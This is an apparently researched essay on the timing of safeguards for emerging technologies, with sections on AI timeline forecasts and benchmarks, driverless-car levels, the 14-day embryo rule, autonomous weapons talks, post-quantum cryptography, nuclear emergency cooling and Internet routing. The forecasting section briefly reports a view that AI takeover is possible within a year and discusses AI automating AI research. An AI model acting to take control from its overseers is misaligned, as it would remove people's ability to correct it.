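Driverless cars are the clearest example of forecasts that were too optimistic. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. By late 2024 driverless cars provided 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Mayland expects the share to reach 2.2 percent in 2027, below the experts' median forecast of 7.3 percent, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city.

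Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar mistake in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton was thinking about how well software could read a scan, but radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals have to decide who is responsible for an error.

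In both cases the forecasters went wrong mainly by assuming that a technical ability would spread by itself. The 2022 tournament fits this pattern, since forecasters who underestimated AI's ability in mathematics were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, both of which need expensive physical plants.

Some software and business forecasts have also predicted events too early. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions after a year. Its *Predictions* says that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this wrong a year later, but the prediction has since come true.

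### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median was later, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

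At first, events seemed to support more cautious forecasts. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the expected date for full automation of coding three to five years later. Two months after that, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

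In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed little in the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but they acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the group's original method, which extrapolated from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knows what task length, if any, would correspond to full automation.

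The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

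They changed their minds mainly because of an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined measure of test scores. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was uncertain. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

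However, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that two models it tested had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. This result is compatible with METR's estimate, since AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments long before it can produce the best ideas. But a superhuman AI researcher would need to do both, so METR's estimate alone does not establish that one will arrive in 2027.

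Other forecasters still disagree widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that there are many sceptics. In April and May 2026, the LEAP experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it comes this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

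The same panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This error of a few months is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though it does not show that the panel is wrong about that date.

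### Whether benchmarks predict danger

For safeguards, the important question is when AI will become dangerous, and a good forecast of test scores may not answer it. A survey by the group AI Digest allows a direct comparison, because around the start of 2025 it asked 421 people about both. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

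| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

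These forecasts were good on the whole, though the largest error was on the benchmark closest to a dangerous use. The forecasters did worse when asked about danger itself. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of high risk either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first would be hard, and they were probably right, but models met the definition in the second way.

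The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the institute published the study in July 2025. The specialists' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached this level.

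Officials who had timed safeguards to that forecast would have been at least five years late. But the test consists of questions, and someone who gets good answers from a model still has to do the laboratory work. A high score is therefore a reason to check for danger quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a novice could now make a virus.

Benchmarks for AI research have the same limitation. Models passed the human expert's score on RE-Bench in 2025, about when forecasters expected. But its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, and Epoch AI warns that a good score does not mean AI can automate research. Nearly a year later, Epoch AI's own test of whether models could invent a training method supported that warning.

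A good record of forecasting benchmark results also does not show whom to trust about larger risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions scored so far and their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100. The institute has since begun asking about harm directly. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers losses from cybercrime as well as catastrophes that would kill a tenth of the world's population. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about cybercrime because figures for it come out regularly.

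## Whether anyone could tell when a stage had arrived

A bad forecast does little harm if people notice the stage when it arrives and start building safeguards then. Officials and scientists have tried to make this easier by defining stages in advance. Their definitions for driverless cars, human embryos and autonomous weapons are old enough to compare with what engineers and biologists later made.

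### Driving automation

SAE International, a professional body for engineers, published a scale of driving automation in 2014. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** The driver does all the driving. The car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** The car controls either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** The car controls both, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when needed.
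- **Level 3:** The car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver can look away but must take over when the car asks.
- **Level 4:** The car does all the driving in certain conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without human help.
- **Level 5:** The car can drive itself anywhere that a person could.

Between levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the car. California had already drawn much the same line in a 2012 law on cars that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. Rules that took effect in 2014 required companies testing such cars to get a permit, train their test drivers, carry insurance and report crashes. The rules did not cover level 2 cars because a licensed driver was still in charge and already subject to ordinary traffic law.

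The weakness of SAE levels is that they describe what the manufacturer intends the driver to do, not how well the car drives. According to the standard, no set of tests can determine a car's level. Two cars with identical software can be at different levels if only one manufacturer tells its drivers to watch the road.

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in what it called self-driving cars, each with an employee at the wheel. It had no permit, although a permit cost $150 and twenty companies already had one. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, argued that the cars needed constant monitoring and so were no more autonomous under the law than a Tesla. That reading would have exempted nearly every test car in the state, since California's rules then required a trained person to monitor them. A week later the state revoked the registrations of Uber's 16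 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's operator looked at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight. A permit requirement like California's might not have prevented the death, because Uber had obtained a California permit a year earlier for much the same cars.

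California won that dispute partly because Uber had advertised its cars as self-driving. Tesla's Autopilot, released to customers in October 2015, was harder to deal with. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, so it was plainly level 2. But drivers tend to stop watching a car that rarely makes mistakes, and some used Autopilot as if it were level 3.

Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, closed its investigation eight months later without finding a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that Autopilot had let Brown go for long periods without paying attention. It recommended that manufacturers stop level 2 systems from working on roads they were not designed for, and repeated the recommendation after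 a fatal Tesla crash in California in 2018.

NHTSA then stopped relying on the line between levels 2 and 3, at least for collecting information. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report serious crashes in which a level 2 or more advanced system had been running in the thirty seconds before impact. The first ten months of reports covered 392 level 2 crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas. These figures don't show that Teslas were more dangerous, since Tesla had more cars with such systems on the road and received crash data from them automatically.

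In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, for a software update that strengthened warnings to inattentive drivers. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It also opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

Waiting probably failed here by the standard this reference uses for past cases, because people died before the safeguard came and a better one was available. In 2017 General Motors launched a level 2 system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check that drivers were looking at the road.

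The level 2 line still mattered in early 2026. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), could handle whole journeys through city streets but remained level 2, while Tesla used a version of the same software for robotaxis in Texas. Companies had been late in delivering driverless cars, but cars that needed a supervisor had spread well before then. Some regulators have written rules for level 2 systems. European countries apply a United Nations regulation, in effect since 2024, that requires these systems to check that drivers are paying attention. California challenged Tesla's marketing, and in early 2026 the company stopped using the name Autopilot there to avoid a suspension of its sales licence.

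### The 14-day rule

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a ban on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that time a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo starts to form a body. That is also roughly the last point at which one embryo can split into twins, so the committee could treat it as the start of an individual. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

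The rule barely restricted scientists at first, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. By accepting it, they got public permission to do research that many people found disturbing. The safeguard was adopted some thirty years before anyone could break it, which is the opposite of what people who make the "too early" argument recommend.

In 2016 teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days, then stopped to obey the limit. Everyone could tell in advance when the embryos would reach it. But the rule now kept the researchers from studying the following weeks, when the organs begin to form and many pregnancies fail.

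In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing human embryos past 14 days from its list of banned research. It recommended that reviewers consider proposals case by case in countries where the law allows them. Critics could fairly complain that scientists had accepted the limit only while it didn't restrict their work. Supporters replied that the benefits of longer culture had been hypothetical in 1984 and no longer were. In Britain, where only Parliament can change the limit, the fertility regulator recommended in late 2024 that it be extended to 28 days.

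Stem-cell embryo models are a harder problem because the 14-day limit may not apply to them. Biologists grow these structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group in Israel reported models that resembled a 14-day human embryo after about eight days of growth. The models had no fertilisation date to count from, so "14 days" had no clear meaning. Looking for the primitive streak may not help either. In 2017 John Aach, George Church and colleagues at Harvard warned that researchers might build entities that skip the streak but still develop features people care about, such as tissue that can feel pain. They suggested basing limits on those features directly.

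Regulators and scientists have handled embryo models in different ways. Australian law defines an embryo partly by its potential to reach the primitive streak stage, however it began, and in 2021 the country's licensing committee decided that one kind of model counted as an embryo. British scientists and ethicists wrote a voluntary code for models in 2024. The International Society for Stem Cell Research at first required closer review only for models that represented the whole embryo, but in 2025 it dropped that distinction and asked for oversight of all three-dimensional models. It also banned growing them to the point where they might survive as a baby. Nobody has shown that a human model could develop that far, so regulators still have time, but setting the original limit early did not spare them from having to decide how to treat models.

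### Autonomous weapons

Governments never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, which they have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. At the first meeting, France and the United States said it was premature even to define such weapons because nobody was using them yet, according to Boulanin and Grip's *Humanitarian arms control*. Austria proposed a moratorium on developing them, and Spain answered that this would be premature without an agreed definition. Together, these objections would have delayed any moratorium until the weapons were already in use.

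Sweden pointed out that automation is a continuum, so it is hard to say where autonomy begins. A UN research institute suggested looking at particular functions, such as choosing a target and deciding to fire. The *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) still said that the talks concerned "future weapons", which excluded remotely piloted aircraft and everything else already in service. The delegation called it "premature" to decide where the talks should lead. The United States did have its own safeguard, a Pentagon directive requiring senior officials to review proposals for autonomous weapons.

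Defense One (2017) reported that Russia had said that November that the "lack of working samples" was the main problem with the discussion about autonomous weapons. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018), the Russian Federation proposed excluding existing highly automated weapons and all drones. It also objected to defining autonomous weapons by their ability to identify a target and order a strike, because weapons already in use would then count. In 2024 the Russian Federation again excluded "existing" systems, which by then included whatever armies had introduced since 2018, and still called it premature to negotiate rules. If every weapon is excluded from the definition once it exists, the stage at which negotiating rules is no longer premature can never arrive.

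Britain defined autonomous weapons as machines so capable that their arrival seemed distant. To qualify, a weapon had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In 2018 a House of Lords committee called this definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. Article 36 campaigns for a treaty, but independent experts made similar complaints. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that the wording made such weapons seem unlikely to exist "for a long time, if ever".

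In December 2023, a second Lords committee proposed a simpler definition, covering any system that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention. Ministers refused to adopt any definition because, according to the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), campaigners would treat one as the starting point for a ban, which ministers considered a threat to British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Ministers also argued that the laws of war already prohibit the misuse the committee feared. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), one speaker objected that without a definition, Britain could say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

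#### The Libya report

In March 2021 a UN panel reported what may have been the first attack by an autonomous weapon. The year before, forces allied with Libya's government had pursued retreating fighters with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that anyone died in an autonomous attack. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone could attack autonomously.

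Experts read the same passage differently. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article in which the analyst Zak Kallenborn said the passage "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the drones could have been used that way, but that nobody knew whether they were. The article also describes the Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, which circles an area for up to nine hours and dives on any radar it detects. Depending on the definition, autonomous weapons arrived in the 1980s or in 2020, or have not arrived yet.

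More facts might not have settled whether the threshold was crossed. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN research institute, concludes that this is "impossible to say". An autonomous drone looks just like one that a person is flying, so witnesses could not have told the difference. Even taking a captured drone apart may not reveal what it can do. The harm is also hard to judge, because nobody can count the people killed by autonomous weapons without knowing which weapons were autonomous.

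The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules that depend much less on how advanced a weapon is. In 2021 it defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. It asked governments to ban the unpredictable ones and those that target people, and to limit where, for how long and against what the rest may operate. But this definition is broad enough to cover old weapons, arguably even landmines, so governments would be regulating weapons they have used for decades.

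#### Drones in Ukraine

Drones in the war in Ukraine are becoming automated one function at a time. Ukrainian companies make software that adds target recognition, navigation or control of the final approach to an ordinary drone, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. These functions are valuable because electronic jamming often breaks the link between a drone and its pilot. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports Bondar's finding that drones with such systems often need only one or two attempts to hit a target instead of eight or nine.

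Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press much the same in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, but added that soldiers were already using "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and guidance in the last moments of an attack.

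Progress has also been uneven. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones that pilots control through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Most uncrewed systems still depend on a continuous link to a person, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. People can therefore reasonably say that fully autonomous weapons have not arrived. But they could say so just as reasonably after each further addition of autonomy, and none of these additions is an obvious moment to start making rules.

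#### The November 2026 conference

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted at the United Nations for a resolution on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Three weeks later the parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block negotiations.

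*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of bargaining. Løvold writes for an organisation that wants a treaty, but he describes specific changes in wording. At about two in the morning, the draft called on governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the verb was "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were no longer in the text.

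Governments have until the end of 2028 to draft a text and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss hosts called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

By then the main dispute had shifted from how to define autonomous weapons to whether a treaty was needed. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Both could have held these positions even if everyone agreed that autonomous weapons had arrived, so a better definition alone would probably not have produced a treaty.

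### Three causes of blurring

Autopilot, embryo models and the Kargu-2 made headlines around the world, but people disagreed about whether these technologies had reached the stage that called for safeguards. The disagreement had three causes.

It can be hard to tell when a technology has reached a given stage if it develops gradually. Drones gained autonomy one function at a time, so no single day marks the change. A rule can still work if a government picks a measurable point and keeps to it, though some decisions near the line will be arbitrary. Embryos also develop gradually, and day 14 is a somewhat arbitrary limit, but researchers working with them in 2016 knew exactly when they had to stop.

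Developers can also avoid a definition, and more precise wording may not prevent this. The SAE levels are quite precise, but a carmaker decides for itself whether the driver is supposed to supervise. Britain and Russia similarly favoured definitions of autonomous weapons that excluded their own weapons. Some AI companies' thresholds could be avoided in the same way, because the company that would have to slow down also judges whether its model has crossed them. NHTSA's crash-reporting order was harder to avoid because it applied whether or not a carmaker called its system autonomous.

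Even when a definition is clear and everyone follows it in good faith, a new method it doesn't cover may produce the same capability. Embryo models are the best example. Australia's approach, which is based on what an entity could become, covers more of these methods than counting days from fertilisation does. But it requires regulators to judge an entity's potential when nobody can ethically test it by letting the entity grow.

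## Whether safeguards could be built after the stage arrived

Even if everyone recognises a stage on the day it arrives, somebody still has to design a safeguard, build it and persuade people to use it before serious harm occurs. Cryptographers have expressed this condition as a simple sum.

### The lead-time inequality

Much of the encryption that protects bank payments and state secrets relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, such as finding the two prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one that large. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) warned that users must replace this encryption before such a computer exists, and even sooner if their data has to stay secret for a long time.

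Under Michele Mosca's rule, data is at risk if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years (*x*), replacing its encryption takes 8 years (*y*), and a quantum computer arrives in 15 years (*z*). A record encrypted in year 8, just before the hospital finishes the changeover, needs to stay secret until year 18. An eavesdropper can copy the encrypted record in year 8 and keep it until the machine exists in year 15, so the record is exposed for three years. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish the replacement in five years instead of eight, or to have begun it three years ago.

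The same reasoning applies to any safeguard:

detection delay + lead time ≤ warning gap

The detection delay is the time between the first usable sign that a stage is coming and the decision to act on it. The hospital's warning gap is five years, because any record that an eavesdropper copies after year 5 will still be sensitive when the machine arrives. Its lead time is eight years, so it would be three years late even with no detection delay, and each year of delay adds another year.

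### Quantum-safe encryption

Cryptographers began building safeguards before quantum computers could break existing encryption. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption methods that could resist such an attack, and it received 82 proposals. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

NIST needed much of those eight years to find out which methods were safe. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both methods had survived years of expert study. If NIST had issued a standard in 2018, it might have recommended encryption that a laptop could break.

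Meanwhile, estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break common encryption were falling. RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring a number 2,048 binary digits long. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking it would take 20 million noisy qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025).

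Better methods account for the whole reduction, since both estimates assume hardware with the same speed and error rate. A quantum computer must combine many noisy qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit. The 2025 version of the attack needs about 1,400 logical qubits, down from about 6,200 by the formula in the 2019 paper, but it performs about two and a half times as many basic operations and takes days instead of hours. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design that would need fewer than 100,000 noisy qubits, though it assumes more flexible connections between them. People watching only the machines would have missed all this, because better methods can lower *z* without any new hardware.

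Governments have set most of their deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography in the 2030s. NIST's draft plan would discourage the use of RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Britain wants organisations to move their most important systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035. The European Union has asked member states, in its roadmap, to start by the end of 2026 and to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. In March 2026 Google set itself a deadline of 2029.

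If everyone meets the 2035 deadline, the process will have taken 19 years from NIST's first call. According to Encryption Consulting's *Mapping Mosca's Theorem to Your Unique Q-Day Risk Timeline*, the more aggressive forecasts put a code-breaking quantum computer at around 2030. The company advises on moving to quantum-resistant encryption, so it has an interest in making the move seem urgent. But if those forecasts are right, data encrypted with RSA after 2020 that must stay secret for ten years is already at risk.

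Progress has been quick where a few companies control the software. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's traffic, used quantum-safe encryption. Browser makers and large server operators had switched it on without most users noticing. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, have barely begun to change. They are less urgent in one respect, because nobody can use a future machine to forge a past login. But some devices, such as satellites and industrial controllers, have a built-in signature method and stay in use for decades.

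Nobody yet knows whether the switch to quantum-resistant encryption will be finished in time. Anyone who had waited for a working quantum computer before starting would certainly have been too late to protect long-lived secrets, because eavesdroppers could have been collecting the encrypted data for years.

### Larger reactors and emergency cooling

American nuclear engineers had a good safeguard in the early 1960s, but their reactors became too large for it. According to a short history of the subject by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts of electricity during the late 1960s, when nobody had experience running units much above 200. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". A utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963. By the time the plant started up in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and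 regulated nuclear power, had issued construction permits for 38 larger ones.

Size mattered because a reactor keeps producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay, at first giving off about 7 percent of the heat the reactor produced at full power. A 1,000-megawatt plant produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat to make its electricity, so just after shutdown it would still have about 210 megawatts to remove, compared with about 42 for a 200-megawatt plant. The fuel could melt if a large pipe broke, the cooling water escaped and the emergency cooling also failed.

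In older, smaller nuclear plants, experts were confident that the containment building, a shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, would hold even if the fuel melted. But manufacturers had not enlarged these buildings in proportion to the reactors. In a large plant, molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor or cause an explosion that broke the shell open. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system flooding the core with water, and nobody had tested one in a real reactor.

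J. Samuel Walker, for many years the historian of the NRC, writes in *Containing the Atom* that the AEC's outside safety advisers were reviewing two large plants in the summer of 1966 and found that neither manufacturer could say how to cope with a melted core. The advisers drafted a letter calling for better designs and a vigorous research programme within two years. The commissioners feared that the letter would alarm the public and hurt the industry, so they asked the advisers to hold it back, and the commissioners set up a task force instead.

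The task force, under the reactor expert William Ergen, had about two months to report and took a year. Its report of October 1967 was the first official public statement that an accident could break through containment. It also said that existing emergency cooling was reliable, although Ergen and a minority of his colleagues thought many of the conclusions were judgements rather than "solid fact". The AEC published the report with a press release that left out the report's findings.

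The facts were supposed to come from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho where engineers would deliberately cause such an accident. In 1967 the AEC changed LOFT's main purpose from studying an uncontrolled meltdown to testing emergency cooling. Walker's account shows that the project kept falling behind schedule.

| Date of estimate | What officials expected |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Reactor ready by 1965 |
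| January 1964 | Main accident test by winter 1968 |
| July 1965 | Main accident test in April 1969 |
| 1967 | First tests with a nuclear core in 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Main nuclear tests from late 1974 |
| What happened | First nuclear accident test in December 1978 |

The change of purpose alone kept construction nearly at a standstill for two years. The contractor was badly managed, and the AEC insisted on strict quality standards for a reactor it meant to damage. The AEC was also moving money to a new type of reactor, the fast breeder, and its spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million.

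More fundamentally, Walker finds that officials did not think the research was pressing because they believed the existing plants were safe. That belief was hard to correct. When the AEC asked for a larger safety budget, the government's budget office asked why the agency needed more money if it was already licensing the plants as safe.

In late 1970, researchers in Idaho ran much smaller tests, using an electrically heated core nine inches long instead of the 144 inches of a real one. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of the water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model had only one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the researchers had not expected it, so they could not trust the calculations behind the licences.

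The AEC acted quickly after the laboratory reported the results in February 1971. By June it had issued interim rules that capped the temperature of the fuel's metal casing in an accident. A few plants had to cut their peak power by 2 to 8 percent. Critics called the rules vague, and some of the AEC's own scientists shared their doubts. Public hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The AEC announced the final rule in December 1973, with small but important changes from the interim one.

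Once officials wanted a crude limit, they needed about four months to impose one, and they could probably have done so in 1967. But finding out whether the cooling systems worked took more than a decade.

LOFT ran its first nuclear accident test on 9 December 1978, when about seventy commercial reactors were already operating in the United States. Idaho National Engineering Lab's *Quick look report on LOFT nuclear experiment L2-2* says the test simulated a complete break in a large reactor's inlet pipe and met all its objectives. Time magazine reported that critics complained nobody had really tested a core cooling system in 27 years of atomic power.

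Less than four months later, on 28 March 1979, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC notes that the crisis ended without a major release of dangerous radiation. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling, which had started as designed. No large pipe broke, so it would be wrong to blame the accident on LOFT's delays. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry panel on safety research, had objected in 1968 to all the attention on sudden, complete pipe breaks, because "things don't break that way". Researchers were neglecting more likely accidents, as he argued, but he was wrong to conclude that the industry already knew enough.

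The large-scale test followed the advisers' 1966 warning and came just before the first serious accident, but only by luck. Research continued long after the accident. Between 1978 and 1985, the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) ran 38 accident scenarios in the LOFT reactor, including a re-creation of the Three Mile Island accident.

### Internet security

The Internet grew out of a research network that linked four American sites in 1969. Most of its early users were academics and engineers who knew one another or could easily find out who someone was. The designers worried much more about equipment failing than about users attacking each other. In 1988 David Clark, one of the leading designers, published a ranked list of the goals behind the Internet's basic rules, and security was not on it.

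On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers. It exploited bugs in common software, guessed weak passwords, and entered machines that let in users from other "trusted" machines without a password. It kept reinfecting the same computers until they could do no other work. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the Internet, was a rough guess.

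Programmers published fixes for the bugs within days, and the US Defense Department set up an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University before the end of the month. Safeguards against faults in individual programs therefore took very little time to build.

Adding safeguards to Internet routing took decades. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. Engineers published the first version of the rules for these announcements, the Border Gateway Protocol, in June 1989. Although the Morris worm had struck seven months earlier, the rules gave a network no way to check whether an announcement was true.

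In 1997 a small American provider mistakenly announced that it was the best route to much of the Internet, and disrupted traffic for hours. In 2008 Pakistan's state telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country, but cut it off across much of the world for about two hours. Criminals have since used false route announcements to steal cryptocurrency.

The main obstacle was not a lack of ideas, since Stephen Kent and his colleagues published a detailed design for secure routing in 2000. From about 2011, the organisations that hand out Internet addresses offered signed records showing which network may announce which addresses. These records did not cover half of the routes for the older and still most common kind of address until May 2024. They give only partial protection, because other networks must choose to reject false announcements and the records do not show whether the rest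 of a route is genuine. A standard that checks the whole route came out in 2017, but hardly anyone uses it.

The main difficulty is that each network pays for its own upgrade while most of the benefit goes to others, and nobody can order every network to upgrade. Encryption of web pages spread much faster because a nonprofit began giving away the certificates that websites need, and the few companies that make browsers started warning users about unencrypted sites. The encrypted share of pages loaded by Firefox users rose from about 40 percent in late 2015 to over 80 percent by 2020.

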